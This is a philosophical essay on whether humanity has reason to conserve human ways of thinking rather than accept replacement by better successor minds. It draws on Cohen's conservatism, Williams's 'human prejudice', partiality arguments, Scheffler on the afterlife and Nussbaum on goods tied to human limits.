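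Languages give this extra step some support. English can express most of what Welsh can, yet people who care about Welsh would not be consoled if its last speakers all became fluent in English. Much of their regret would be about losses to people, such as grandchildren who can't read their grandparents' letters. But we can also regret the death of a language whose speakers left no descendants. Some of that regret may be about what linguists can no longer learn, and it is hard to be sure how much is about the language itself. Fanciullo, who rejects appeals to humanity's final value, would presumably say that none of it is.

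### Why keep the thing and not just its value?

Even if we should care about valuable things and not only about the value in them, it doesn't follow that we should favour the ones that already exist. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, imagines someone who prizes a dress she owns because it belonged to Princess Diana. She loses it in acquiring another of Diana's dresses, which is valuable in the same way and to the same degree. It isn't obvious that she has more to regret than someone who has swapped one ten-dollar bill for another, although she never treated the dress as a mere means. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, makes a similar point with Samuel Scheffler's example of Jill, a painter who wants to paint new pictures. Jill doesn't care about the total amount of art in the world, but she doesn't much care about preserving art either.

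Nebel therefore distinguishes three principles that might explain why we should keep a thing:

- **Existential conservatism**, Cohen's view: if an existing thing is valuable for its own sake, we have reason to preserve it.
- **Attitudinal conservatism**, Scheffler's view: if we value something worth valuing, we have reason to preserve it.
- **Object-affecting conservatism**, Nebel's own view: if a thing is worth caring about for its own sake, we have reason to preserve it when, and because, its preservation is good for it.

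On all three, the reason is only pro tanto, but it holds even when we could have a replacement that is just as good.

Nebel thinks existential conservatism protects too much. A sandcastle may be valuable for its own sake, but we have no reason to make it last forever, even if we could. Cohen might answer that a permanent sandcastle would be less valuable, since part of its charm is that the tide will wash it away. Nebel replies that anyone who lets the sandcastle go for this reason is protecting its value rather than the sandcastle itself, which is what Cohen criticized the curator for doing. Scheffler can say that we value the sandcastle partly as a passing thing, so valuing it doesn't commit us to keeping it. Nebel can say that lasting forever might not benefit a sandcastle.

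Human thinking doesn't seem to have a natural end, as a sandcastle does, or a conversation once the people in it have said what they wanted to say. People pass on a language or a style of argument without expecting anyone to stop using it. But human thinking changes all the time, and someone could regard turning into something else as its natural course.

Pleasant sensations are another problem for Cohen. If you are enjoying one taste and could enjoy a slightly better one instead, you have no reason to keep the first, even though it already exists and is good for its own sake. Nebel's explanation is that we care about pleasure for the sake of the person who feels it. In the test case, B's minds have better experiences than we do, so if human thinking were valuable only for how it feels to the people doing it, nothing of value would be lost by replacing it with theirs.

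Existential conservatism also has trouble with things already lost. Suppose scholars found what seemed to be the second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*, learned that the medieval philosopher Averroes had written it, and could exchange it for the lost original. Nebel thinks they should, but existential conservatism gives them a reason to keep Averroes's book and none to recover Aristotle's. Similarly, if All Souls had just become a Christian rock label, Cohen would surely want to change it back.

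Quigley objects that these examples are too easy, because the replacements are worse than the originals and anyone would want to reverse the exchange. The hard case is one like Future B, where the replacement is at least as good. Suppose B has arrived and its minds could bring human thinking back, but only by giving up their own way of thinking. Existential conservatism gives them a reason to stay as they are. Quigley thinks attachment explains our mixed feelings better, because it outlasts its object and then fades. A few remaining humans might long to reverse the change, but minds born a thousand years later would not. Nebel's view could give reasons both for and against bringing human thinking back, and Nebel accepts that some things may be better off dead or forgotten.

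*Warrants to conserve* (2021) proposes, more simply, that certain properties of a thing, or the value that rests on them, directly warrant conserving it. Human thinking would not have to be unique to be worth conserving on this basis. A cathedral's beauty can be a reason to keep it even if the next town has a more beautiful one. But we would still need to know whether a way of thinking is enough like a cathedral for the same reasoning to apply.

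### A type with no obvious good of its own

A way of thinking is a pattern that billions of people share, rather than a single object like a statue. Pugh and colleagues raise this difficulty for Cohen, arguing that only particular humans exist, not an abstract "humanity". If the bias protects only existing things, it may give each of us a reason not to change ourselves too much, but it would not protect people who have not been born or the pattern they would have continued.

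We can regard the human way of thinking as a tradition with a history, which can exist and come to an end. Cohen thought of All Souls College as one existing thing with an identity to lose, even though none of its founders is still alive. A college lasts because each generation of members takes over its rules, buildings and habits from the one before. The human way of thinking lasts in a similar way, through parents who teach children to talk and teachers who show them how to argue.

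The conservative argument has little force if we think of a human way of thinking as a bare pattern, because nobody can destroy a pattern. Burning every cookbook would not destroy the recipe for bread. Creatures on another planet might one day happen to think exactly as we do, which would bring the pattern back. But I suspect most people who feel that B lacks something would not feel that this made up for it. They seem to care about the tradition, which would still be over.

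Pugh and colleagues come close to accepting this themselves. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has suggested that ensuring all new babies are girls could count as an enhancement. Pugh and colleagues think a conservative could reasonably resist this change, even if the outcome were better, because it would break with the human form of life as it has been so far. No particular person would lose anything, so the conservative must be protecting something that individuals share.

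Attitudinal conservatism handles types most easily, because people plainly value them. Someone can love jazz, or the English countryside in general. Nebel discusses an example very close to the test case, in which people lose the capacity for sexual pleasure but become better able to enjoy intellectual pleasure. Nebel thinks this would be regrettable in itself, and that we can reasonably hope people will go on feeling good in the particular ways they do now, even if they could feel better overall without them. We mind losing a whole kind of pleasure, even though we don't mind exchanging one pleasant sensation for a better one.

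The example is persuasive, but this may be partly because sexual pleasure is bound up with love and marriage, and losing it would presumably damage both. We also picture people who remember what they used to feel. We can remove both factors by imagining that the change affects only people not yet born, who have equally good relationships and never miss the pleasure. Many of us would still feel some regret on behalf of the human race, but less, and it would be harder to say what we regretted. If any regret remains, it is for the loss of a type of pleasure, and anyone who feels it can hardly object in principle to regretting the loss of a way of thinking.

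A more important limitation here is that, on Scheffler's view, the reason to preserve a thing belongs to those who value it. We value our way of thinking, or at least we would if we noticed it, so we have a reason to choose A. B's minds may not value it, in which case they would have no reason to regret its loss. The reason can also disappear gradually. If each generation is attached to the habits of thought it grew up with, and those habits change slightly each time, human thinking could vanish without any generation losing what it valued.

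Quigley ties the reason even more closely to psychology. We put time and attention into the things that make up our lives, and it hurts to lose them. People also need to accept some of what they have, since someone who was always looking for an upgrade would probably be miserable. This sensibly explains why we keep old cars and old friends, but it counts little against B. The transition to B harmed no one, so it caused no painful loss, and B's minds can be perfectly content with what they have.

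Object-affecting conservatism avoids this dependence on what anyone feels, but it applies only if a way of thinking has a good of its own, so that things can go well or badly for it. People and animals clearly do. Nebel is inclined to include much more, and thinks bulldozing an ecosystem is bad for the ecosystem and ending a friendship is bad for the friendship. If that is right, we could say that it was bad for Cornish when its speakers switched to English.

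This is probably only a manner of speaking. What is good for a friendship is nearly always good for the friends, so the example doesn't show that the friendship has interests of its own. To test the idea, we need a case that is bad for the way of thinking but not for anyone who thinks that way, and future B is such a case. People who already believe that traditions can flourish or suffer will say that B was bad for ours, while others will see nobody to feel sorry for. Quigley considers it controversial that objects have this kind of value at all, and remarks that most people happily eat factory-farmed pigs, whose claim to moral concern is far more secure than a painting's.

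Nebel doesn't insist on the broad view. On the narrow view, where only people and other sentient beings have a good, object-affecting conservatism implies that we should preserve each living human but implies nothing about B. Existential conservatism covers a way of thinking if traditions count as existing things, but it is also the version with the worst counterexamples. Attitudinal conservatism easily covers a way of thinking, as long as somebody cares about it.

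### Counting history as part of the value

A consequentialist, who judges choices by the value of their results, may think that none of these principles is necessary. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that a thing can have final value partly because of its history, as Diana's dress does. If an old statue's past is part of its value, then a slightly more beautiful new statue may be less valuable overall, and the curator who refuses to swap them is simply choosing the greater value.

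A thought experiment from Pugh and colleagues supports this. Suppose Michelangelo carved *David* from a unique material, and could later have destroyed it to carve an even more beautiful *Eve*. We would want him to keep *David*. Now suppose he had just enough material to carve both, but as soon as he finished *Eve*, he announced that he could turn it into something better still. It seems much easier to let him. Both statues exist and are beautiful, so Cohen's bias should protect them both. But *Eve*, unlike *David*, has no history of people admiring it.

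If the very long history of human thinking is a source of value, then in the test case A is worth more than its welfare and knowledge suggest, and B may not be better after all. Cohen, by contrast, can admit that B is better and still find something to regret. The conclusion from history is less secure than Cohen's because B's minds descend from our civilisation, so our history is partly theirs, as Roman history is partly Italy's. They will also add to that history. After enough time, B's own way of thinking would be historically significant too, and the advantage ours gets from its age would shrink.

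We may feel that we have a stronger reason to preserve a historic thing than to bring about something else of the same value. Attributing extra value to the historic thing can't explain that difference. Sass also suggests a non-consequentialist explanation, that we owe respect to a cultural and historical heritage or that it is a virtue to have the right kind of connection to one. Neither idea requires the heritage to be a single object, so both can apply fairly easily to a way of thinking.

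However, they may not require anyone to keep thinking that way. Sass mentions the Pyramids, whose loss people everywhere would regard as a tragedy even though the civilisation that built them is long gone. We respect the Pyramids without building more or worshipping pharaohs. B's minds could likewise honour human thought by studying it and looking after what we left behind. If respect is all that our heritage calls for, it gives us a reason not to forget human thinking, but perhaps no reason to continue it.

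### How long the reason can hold out

Even if we have a reason to conserve human thinking, we need to know roughly how strong it is. *The Truth in Conservatism* (2007), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes a draft in which Cohen declines to say how much conservatism should count against other considerations. One reader responded with a mock soup recipe that describes the salt in great detail and adds the pumpkins and water as an afterthought.

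An example with invented numbers shows why the weight matters. Suppose a generation of human thinking is worth 100, a generation of the successors' thinking is worth 110, and the reason to conserve human thinking is worth 20. Suppose also that we count the 20 only once, because human thinking can end only once. Over one generation, keeping human thinking is worth 120 and replacing it is worth 110, so we should keep it. Over two generations, both options are worth 220. Over three, keeping it is worth 320 and replacing it is worth 330, and the gap grows by 10 with each further generation.

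The number of generations before the totals are level is the weight of the reason divided by the gap between the two kinds of mind. If the successors were worth only 101, it would take 20 generations. But over enough generations, the gap adds up to more than any fixed weight. For the totals to take a thousand generations, or about 25,000 years, to level out with successors worth 110, the reason would have to be worth 10,000, as much as a hundred generations of human thinking. A reason worth 20 wouldn't even justify a delay, because if the future is long, we will lose the 20 whenever we make the change, and we lose another 10 for every generation we wait.

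A conservative might say that the reason to keep a valuable tradition applies again in each generation. People in the third generation would also have a valuable tradition, and the same reason as their grandparents to keep it. If the 20 counts every time, keeping the tradition is worth 120 a generation and is always better than replacing it.

This is harder to defend than it looks. If the first generation gives up human thinking, the third generation doesn't have it and so can't fail to conserve it. We could still count its absence as a new loss in every generation, but that amounts to saying that human thinking was really worth 120 and that the score of 100 omitted some of its value. In that case, the successors were never better. That may be true, but Cohen's argument was meant to work without claiming that the scores omitted anything.

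Bader (2013) raises a further problem in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the collection that contains Cohen's essay. Bader reads Cohen as giving existing things extra value, so that we should replace something only when the replacement's ordinary value is higher by more than that extra value. But once we have made the replacement, it exists too and should get extra value of its own. If it does, the successors are worth 130 a generation and human thinking never has the higher total. The totals for each way of counting are as follows.

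| How the reason counts | After 1 generation | After 3 generations | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, for human thinking | Keep 120, replace 110 | Keep 320, replace 330 | Keep 1,020, replace 1,100 |
| Every generation, for human thinking only | Keep 120, replace 110 | Keep 360, replace 330 | Keep 1,200, replace 1,100 |
| Every generation, for whichever minds exist | Keep 120, replace 130 | Keep 360, replace 390 | Keep 1,200, replace 1,300 |

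Cohen could refuse to count the successors' extra value in advance, since whether they get it depends on our choice. Bader answers that it will still count when we look back, so we would dread the replacement beforehand and be glad of it afterwards. In the test case, the people who dread the replacement are not the minds who are glad of it, which makes the reversal less of a problem for Cohen. But Cohen meant this extra value to be something anyone could recognise, so it shouldn't depend on whether someone judges before or after the replacement.

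Bader also shows that the order of events can matter. Suppose, in a case with a single generation, that we could replace human thinking, worth 100, with minds worth either 110 or 125. Only the minds worth 125 beat ours by more than 20, so we should choose those or none. But if we choose the minds worth 110, they then exist, and a replacement must beat them by more than 20 too. The minds worth 125 beat them by only 15, so we should keep the minds we chose, even though choosing them was a mistake.

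Perhaps the reason to keep existing valuable things should not be put on the same scale as welfare and knowledge. Cohen held that justice always trumps the conservative bias, which doesn't sound like weighing one against the other. Bader thinks it more promising to say that existing things have a status we must respect than to give them extra value. On that view nothing special happens in the third generation, because the reason was never weighed against those other goods. But while respect clearly forbids smashing a statue to get a slightly better one, it is less clear that people who freely let their way of thinking lapse, as they might on the way to B, have failed to respect anything. And unless a large enough gain could justify the change, we would have to keep human thinking however much better the alternative was, which Cohen never claimed.

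An outweighed reason can still leave something to regret. But on Bader's reading, Cohen's view implies that if successors were certain to replace us, we would have no reason to regret the loss of human thinking as such. The bias applies to anything that will exist whatever we do, so those successors would have the same claim as we have. This is hard to believe, because a person who knows that her language is certain to die out doesn't have less to be sad about than one who thinks it might be saved.

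## Loyalty to humanity and loss to particular people

A person who mourns a dying language usually does so because it is her own. Similarly, a family may be heartbroken when a fire destroys its blurred photographs, even though no stranger would have wanted them and the world has lost very little. Cohen's conservatism was mostly about losses to the world, such as the destruction of a fine statue, which anyone has a reason to regret. But he also wanted human beings to continue because they are us, and this reason is more like the family's attachment to its photographs. It could give us something to regret in future B even if the world as a whole gained by the change.

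The end of human thinking might be a loss to someone in two ways. We might have a special reason to care about it because we are human, or our own lives might go worse if nobody carried on what we started.

### Williams and the alien visitors

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of loyalty to our species in a late lecture, *The Human Prejudice*. He argues that people can put humans first without believing that humans are more important in absolute terms, as critics often assume they must. He thinks nothing is important in absolute terms. Renaissance writers praised the dignity of man and Martin Luther thought man hideously fallen, but they all assumed that our condition mattered a great deal in the scheme of things. Williams suspects that Bertrand Russell, who lamented how small and brief we are beside the universe, made the same assumption and merely rated us low.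 Williams thinks the universe has no point of view from which our activities could matter or fail to matter. We have only our own point of view, and it is hardly surprising that human beings are more important to us.

A critic can still object that a preference with no reason behind it is just a prejudice, like racism. Williams answers that prejudices have worked differently. Racists seldom offered "he's black" as a reason in itself. They discriminated without explaining themselves or, when pressed, made false claims about intelligence and character. People who favour humans do neither. They openly profess human rights, and if they hear that human beings are in a burning building, they send all the help they can without asking what those human beings are like. If we tried to justify this preference by pointing to language, culture and technology, we would have to explain why these are better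 than the astonishing things insects do. Williams thinks we could only answer that we happen to value them more.

Williams makes a similar point against Peter Singer, who thinks we should care about persons, meaning self-aware beings who see themselves as existing over time, whatever their species. If self-awareness matters because we care about it, then being human matters for the same reason. If self-awareness is simply better, Williams thinks we are again imagining that our qualities are "cheered on by the universe", a phrase Grau quotes approvingly in *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016).

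This seems too quick. Someone can think suffering is bad, whoever suffers, without believing that it is bad from a cosmic point of view. The university course notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* point out that people who side with animals also do so from a human point of view. So even if Williams is right that we have only our own point of view, it doesn't follow that we should favour ourselves. We might compare the two futures from a human point of view and decide that B is better.

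Williams's most famous example is about visitors from space. The Daily Princetonian's *finding humanity in movie aliens* (2002) reports Williams saying that science fiction usually makes loyalty easy by imagining horrific aliens who want to wipe us out. Williams's visitors look disgusting, but they are wiser and fairer than we are. They conclude that the world would go better if they painlessly removed our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities, or perhaps if they removed us. Williams thinks the only question left is "Which side are you on?" (quoted in Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth*, 2011).

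Williams compares those who would resist to a people defending its culture against a stronger group that wants to absorb it. We understand such people even when we disagree with them, so he concludes that we already have the idea of loyalty to a group and can apply it to our species. He knows that such loyalty often comes with lies and violence. But he doubts that a philosopher who cares only about persons could justify resisting, since by that philosopher's own standards the urge to resist might be one more self-serving prejudice.

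The painless version is very close to the test case. Nobody dies, and afterwards there are minds with fewer faults that no longer think as we do. But the aliens impose the change, whereas B comes about without coercion, and much of our sympathy with the resisters may come from a dislike of conquest. To test whether loyalty matters by itself, we have to imagine that the aliens only offer the change and that most people want to accept. Someone who still felt that accepting was a kind of betrayal would be feeling the loyalty Williams describes. Many people probably would, though less strongly than if the aliens had used force.

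### Whether this is racism on a larger scale

Singer answers Williams's question by saying "I'm on the side that does what is right," and Grau admires his candour. Singer finds it far-fetched that a fair-minded judge could ever decide to remove our species. But if removing us really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he thinks we should overcome the tribal instinct to resist. This answer does not strictly apply to the choice between A and B, because Future A need not contain great injustice or misery. Still, he also wants to increase happiness, so he would probably choose B.

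Julian Savulescu, whose principle of procreative beneficence Shiller borrowed, challenges Williams on the comparison with racism. He says it is a historical accident that racists felt the need to invent justifications. They could have treated race as a basic reason, as Williams treats humanity, and they would still have been wrong. Savulescu also thinks that species membership is arbitrary, since it depends on chromosomes or on who can breed with whom. If we discovered that half the people around us were made of silicon rather than carbon, we probably wouldn't be very bothered, and Savulescu takes this to show that we never cared about species.

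Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes work in practice and never claimed that the difference proved there was nothing wrong with humanism. Grau thinks we would go on regarding the silicon neighbours as human. People had the concept of a human being long before they knew about genes, and it has always involved ideas about how to treat one another. The philosopher Cora Diamond's example is that we don't eat our dead, although a corpse is neither rational nor conscious. *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (Patrone, 2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu, and Grau notes that Patrone too denies that Williams had a purely biological concept in mind.

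In *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice*, Diamond (2018) argues that Singer and other critics have misunderstood Williams's essay, which she connects with his wider criticism of moral theory. Williams doubted that any theory could determine, from outside human life, which of our concerns we should keep. Someone who shares this doubt will not be troubled that loyalty to humanity lacks a further justification. But a racist could appeal to the same doubt when a theory challenged his deepest concerns, and we would want to say more to him than that we don't share them.

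If the silicon neighbours are human because they talk, joke and mourn as we do, then loyalty to humanity is partly loyalty to a way of living and thinking. That loyalty could extend to an uploaded mind that still thought like its original, but might not extend to biological descendants who had become quite alien. Grau's version is more useful here than simple loyalty to a species because it explains why someone might mind the end of human thinking even if *Homo sapiens* survived.

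Savulescu's objection to Williams becomes stronger once there are successor minds. In *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* (2016), Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu suggest that we have never had to justify favouring humans because, as far as we know, only humans can understand the claim that someone is human. Women and victims of racism, by contrast, could and did ask why they were treated as less important. Williams himself observes that animals will never speak up for themselves as oppressed groups have done, so we will always have to act as their trustees. Successor minds could speak up for themselves very well, and if one of them asked why we preferred our own kind, "because we are human" would sound much more like the prejudices Williams wanted to distinguish it from.

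Williams's former student Jeff McMahan raises a different objection in *Bernard Williams*. He points out that partiality comes in degrees. I have much more reason to help my child than to help a stranger, but hardly more reason to help a stranger from my own country than one from abroad. McMahan puts shared species at the weak end, next to shared race. He adds that a special relationship can give us more reason to help someone, but does not make it more acceptable to harm everybody else. It would be absurd to think I had much less reason not to kill a man because he was not my son. Loyalty could not entitle us to destroy successor minds that already existed, but it might still entitle us not to create them.

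### Partiality that rests on a valuable relationship

Savulescu has also helped build a better case for the loyalty he criticises. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, start from the ordinary belief that you may save your drowning brother instead of two strangers, but not because he shares your race or sex. They think the difference is that your relationship with your brother is valuable for its own sake. Panickssery, who rejects successionism, likewise compares caring about humanity with caring about one's family. But nobody has met more than a tiny fraction of humanity, so Pugh and colleagues turn to accounts of loyalty to a nation.

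The philosopher Thomas Hurka thinks such loyalty has two bases, a shared history and the good that the group has produced. Two former SS soldiers share an evil history, so it gives neither a reason to favour the other. A man would have no special reason to favour a perfect replica of his wife, even though it had all her good qualities, because he has never shared a life with it. Most people in a country never meet, but together they may have created something like a national health service. Hurka thinks loyalty to a nation rests mainly on such goods, though they give us weaker reasons to favour our compatriots than we have to favour people we know.

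Pugh and colleagues apply both bases to humanity. Chimpanzees share much of our biological past, and dogs have lived in our homes for thousands of years, but only humans were part of the history in which we developed and used the capacities that make us persons. Humanity has also produced science, art and a great deal of welfare. It has done terrible things too, so the argument depends on the judgment that the good outweighs the bad. Pugh and colleagues think most people would agree, though Schopenhauer and Benatar would not.

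A loyal human might say of B's minds, as of the replica of the wife, that however admirable they are, we have not shared a history with them. But whether this is true depends on how B comes about. If humans and artificial minds spent several centuries running cities and curing diseases together, they would share a history and would have produced many goods. Hurka's two bases would then give humans some reason to be loyal to their successors as well. The reason to prefer humans would be strongest if the successors arrived suddenly and had taken no part in our lives.

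Pugh and colleagues test how strong this loyalty is by changing Williams's burning building. If we heard that the human beings inside were permanently unconscious, we would be much less eager to send all the help we had. If we could save either a permanently unconscious human or a benevolent extraterrestrial with all the capacities of a person, we ought to save the extraterrestrial. So Williams's original example probably works because we assume that the human beings inside are persons. If the choice were between an ordinary human being and the extraterrestrial, Pugh and colleagues think we may save the human, because our shared history can break the tie.

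*Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* allows loyalty to humanity to do more than break ties. It holds that if we could save either humanity or an alien civilisation that was objectively more valuable, we could permissibly save humanity, "at least up to a point". It compares this to someone putting her family first even though she could do more good elsewhere. The paper does not say where this point lies. Its position is also hard to reconcile with the claim in Pugh and colleagues' companion chapter that partiality for humanity gives "only very weak reasons", which count only after we have met our duties to all persons. If the aliens are persons, and there are more of them or they have more to lose, a reason that only breaks ties can't justify letting them die.

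This matters less for the test case, because choosing A would not mean letting anyone in B die. B's minds would never exist, so they would have no complaint. Pugh and colleagues offer this reply on behalf of people who oppose radical enhancement, and they accept it. They conclude that loyalty could give us a reason not to replace humans with superior posthumans, even if doing so would clearly be beneficial from an impartial point of view. Shiller's principle of Future Beneficence counts against this, but loyalty to our own is one of the usual grounds for declining to provide a benefit.

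Pugh and colleagues see several limits to their argument. If we had to alter human nature to stop a small group from destroying everyone, the value of the people we would save should outweigh our loyalty to human nature. Like Cohen's bias, loyalty leaves room for many enhancements. They also admit that the whole idea may be unsound. The philosophers John Cottingham and Samuel Scheffler, who have both defended other kinds of partiality, doubt that humanity is the right kind of group to be partial to. If Cottingham and Scheffler are right, loyalty to humanity may be only the prejudice that Singer attacked.

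However, even a weak loyalty can make sense of regret. Suppose you rightly save two strangers and your brother drowns. Nobody would deny that you had more to be sad about than if a third stranger had drowned. In the same way, a human could vote for B on impartial grounds and still mourn human thinking as something of her own. Her grief would not make B any worse for people who were not human.

### What we need from the people who come after us

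The end of human thinking might also damage the lives of people who saw it coming. In *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler imagines that humanity has become infertile and will die out, although everyone now alive will live out a normal life. He thinks many people would no longer find their work worth doing. A cancer researcher might give up if her research would take a century, but Scheffler thinks much more ordinary activities would suffer too, because we value them as part of something that others will go on valuing. He thinks we depend on future strangers for our confidence that anything matters.

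In *A good exit*, Handfield considers this the most powerful kind of reason we have to prolong the species. The philosopher James Lenman had earlier compared our dismay at extinction to that of a couple who long for children and learn they cannot have any. On this view, the loss falls mainly on the last few generations, whose projects stop too soon. Plato has much less to lose because his projects have already had more than two thousand years of attention.

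If Scheffler is right, the last humans might have suffered a serious loss even if no one was killed or coerced on the way to B. They might have been free and healthy, but they knew that nobody would carry on what they cared about. Assuming that the change harmed no one therefore means assuming that B's minds do some of what human descendants would have done.

Handfield gives a simple model that helps with the question of whether they could. A generation's well-being is w = p + s(n), where p is the private goods it enjoys whatever happens later, s(n) is the shared goods it gets when later generations carry on its projects, and n is the total number of generations. Handfield argues that later generations must be culturally connected to us but need not belong to our species. If unrelated aliens in a distant galaxy happened to achieve everything we hope our descendants will, this would not add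 to our well-being. Handfield also suggests that a more detailed model could give closer cultural relations more weight.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the last human generation has private goods worth 60 and would get shared goods worth 40 if human descendants continued its projects. Its lives are then worth 100 with human descendants and 60 if nobody comes afterwards. If successor minds do as much for its projects as humans would have done, but their cultural connection to us counts for only half, the total is 80. If they do twice as much, perhaps because they are much better scientists, the total returns to 100. On this model, sufficiently able successors could make up for their weaker cultural connection to us.

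The average would hide large differences between people. A mathematician who wants a conjecture settled might be delighted with B's minds. A comedian who wants a tradition of stand-up to survive has less to hope for, unless the successors have something like our sense of humour. The successors might also continue a project without valuing it. B's minds might preserve every string quartet because the patterns are useful for testing instruments. This is probably not what the composers wanted from posterity, and Scheffler's account supports that view, since he thinks we depend on future people valuing things similar to what we value.

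Future A will also end one day. In about five billion years the Sun will swallow the Earth, and Handfield thinks that even a species that escaped to other stars would eventually run out of usable energy. Some generation must be the last, and if it has no successors, nobody will carry on its projects. The last humans in B could be better off in this respect than the last humans in A. They would live much earlier, but Lenman says that from an impersonal standpoint it makes no very obvious difference when this misfortune happens, since it has to happen to someone.

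### Who could complain

Scheffler's idea also gives contractualists a way to take the loss seriously. In a contractualist paper, Finneron-Burns did not count the end of rational life and civilisation as a wrong to anyone, because only individuals can reject a principle and civilisation is not an individual. People who will never be born have nothing to reject. B gives even less ground for complaint if rational life and civilisation continue there.

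But a living person who despairs because everything she worked for will be abandoned has a complaint of her own. Her despair belongs with the psychological trauma that Finneron-Burns counts as grounds for complaint. Whether anyone has wronged her depends on the alternative. If humanity is ending because most people have chosen not to have children, they could prevent her despair only by having children they don't want. That is a much heavier burden than hers, so she could not reasonably demand it. She might have a better case against a government or a company that replaced human life quickly, for profit, when it could have waited a few generations with little sacrifice.

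A contractualist can therefore say that the transition to B wrongs nobody if it is free and slow enough. Someone who thinks choosing B would be *wrong* even if everyone consented needs a different moral theory.

### Partial reasons and the last human

Handfield argues that our main reasons for keeping our species going are partial ones, because the impartial ones turn out to be weak or unreliable. To test whether it is good in itself for a species to last, he compares a human race the size of New York's population that lives for a short time with one the size of an English town that lasts much longer. If both contain the same number of equally good lives, he sees no reason to prefer the second. He also doubts that preserving works of art gives us much reason. Suppose a meteorite will kill everyone, but the paintings in the Uffizi Gallery in Florence could survive for some years afterwards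 if one person first received a painful kick in the shins. Handfield finds it very hard to believe that the paintings' survival would justify the kick.

The Uffizi example shows that unseen paintings have little value compared with pain. It is weaker evidence about B, where there would be minds to look at the paintings, and weaker still about human thinking, which can't go on without anyone to do it. But it is a reason to be less confident that the end of human thinking would be a great loss to the world, because our apparent concern for the paintings may be concern for the people who love them.

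The prospect of more good lives would be an impartial reason to continue, but Handfield expects impartial reasons to favour stopping eventually. When the universe becomes so hostile that any future life would be wretched, it would be better to have no more children, even though the people then alive would still want someone to carry on their projects. He thinks they may have to choose between what is good for them and what is best, and that their attachment may keep them from seeing that it is time to stop. A successionist could similarly say that our time to stop comes when better minds become available, and that we can't see this because we would be the last. But avoiding wretched lives is much more urgent than replacing good lives with better ones, so our partial reasons are more likely to outweigh the case for replacement than the case for stopping in a dying universe.

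Once B arrives, nobody is left to have these reasons. The minds in B are not human, and if they reason as Williams does, they will be loyal to their own kind. Similarly, a family's special reason to treasure its photographs does not pass to whoever buys the house. So if the end of human thinking is a loss only to us, it may seem to stop being a loss when the last of us dies.

If, as in Handfield's model, later generations can make our lives go better or worse by what they do with our projects, then something can be bad for people who are already dead. Handfield accepts that we can lose out without being there to notice, as someone who dies young does. B's minds could then fail us by forgetting everything we cared about, even though no one would be left to be bothered by it. People who think that nothing can harm the dead will reject this, but they can still accept that humans had a reason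 for regret while they were alive, which is when they would have to choose between A and B.

B's minds might have some reason to be loyal to us. If they came out of our civilisation, they would share at least part of its history, and people often feel they owe something to ancestors they never met. A similar feeling could lead B's minds to take our projects seriously, but it would not require them to think as we did. Even if they knew that we could have chosen A, our loyalty to ourselves would give them no reason to wish that we had.

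## Goods that may exist only for minds like ours

A defender of human thinking might hope for a stronger reason than loyalty, namely a good that anyone ought to recognise and that B cannot contain. Such a good is more likely to depend on our limits than on our abilities, since B's minds could have all of our abilities. We die, depend on one another, forget things and learn slowly, and some of what we value most may exist only for creatures with these limits.

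### Why Odysseus went home

In the *Odyssey*, the nymph Calypso offers to make Odysseus immortal if he stays on her island. She tells him that the voyage home will be miserable and that she is better looking than his wife. Odysseus admits that Penelope is less beautiful and will age and die, but he wants to go home anyway. He never explains why. Thomas Van Nortwick and Rob Hardy, in Dickinson College Commentaries, think he could not have explained himself without offending Calypso. On their reading, he prefers a life in which he has to keep proving himself to one in which nothing changes. Menelaus, another veteran of Troy, will get what Odysseus declines. The gods plan to send him to the Elysian Fields, where life is easy and he will never die.

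The philosopher Martha Nussbaum (1990), in *Love’s Knowledge*, takes this refusal as the starting point of an essay called "Transcending Humanity". She argues that a god's life has no room for much of what is best in ours. Odysseus himself is weak evidence for this, since he mainly wants his own wife and his own home. If Calypso had offered to make Penelope immortal too and send the couple back to Ithaca together, he might have accepted at once. Nussbaum needs a reason to turn down even that offer. Applied to the test case, her argument would run roughly as follows:

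1. Some goods, such as courage, consist partly in dealing well with a human limit.
2. A being without that limit could not have those goods, or would have little reason to care about them.
3. B's minds do not have our limits.
4. So B lacks some goods that A contains, whatever else B has more of.

We can accept all this and still want to improve ourselves. *Judaism and Theology in Martha Nussbaum's Ethics* (2003) describes the transcendence Nussbaum defends as internal, meaning that it stays within a human context. People can try to become much braver or fairer, as long as they aim at human bravery and fairness.

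The third premise is the easiest to attack. The test case doesn't make B's minds immortal or invulnerable, and Shiller pointed out that designers can give successors limits too. In *Vulnerable Cyborgs*, Coeckelbergh (2011) argues that even beings who had escaped disease and old age would remain highly vulnerable, because they would still depend on one another. A mind that runs on a computer needs electricity, and it can presumably be lonely. So Nussbaum has to show that some goods need *our* limits, not just limits of some kind, and the limit she relies on most is death.

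### Courage, friendship and grief

In *The Therapy of Desire* (1994), Nussbaum holds that courage is a way of acting in the face of death, so Homer's gods can have only a pale imitation of it. Fischer (1999), in *Contribution on Martha Nussbaum's The Therapy of Desire*, replies that immortals could still risk terrible pain, disfigurement, financial ruin or separation from the people they love, and that facing these would take something very like courage. Nussbaum set a weaker requirement in an earlier book, *The Fragility of Goodness*. According to First Things' *Moral Luck and the Fragility of the Good Life*, she says there that courage needs a risk of death "or of serious damage". This weaker requirement is more plausible, but it means that B's minds can be brave, because their lives can go badly.

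Marshall Bierson, a Christian who expects to be immortal one day and would like virtue to matter even then, considers the same problem in *And All Shall Be Changed*. He thinks an immortal could have a courageous character without ever acting on it, if she would have risked her life had she been mortal. But she would have little reason to care whether this was true of her, just as Bierson would not be hurt to learn that he lacked the physique to hunt with a spear. On his view, courage might survive in a safe world, but it would matter less, as it does to a retired veteran.

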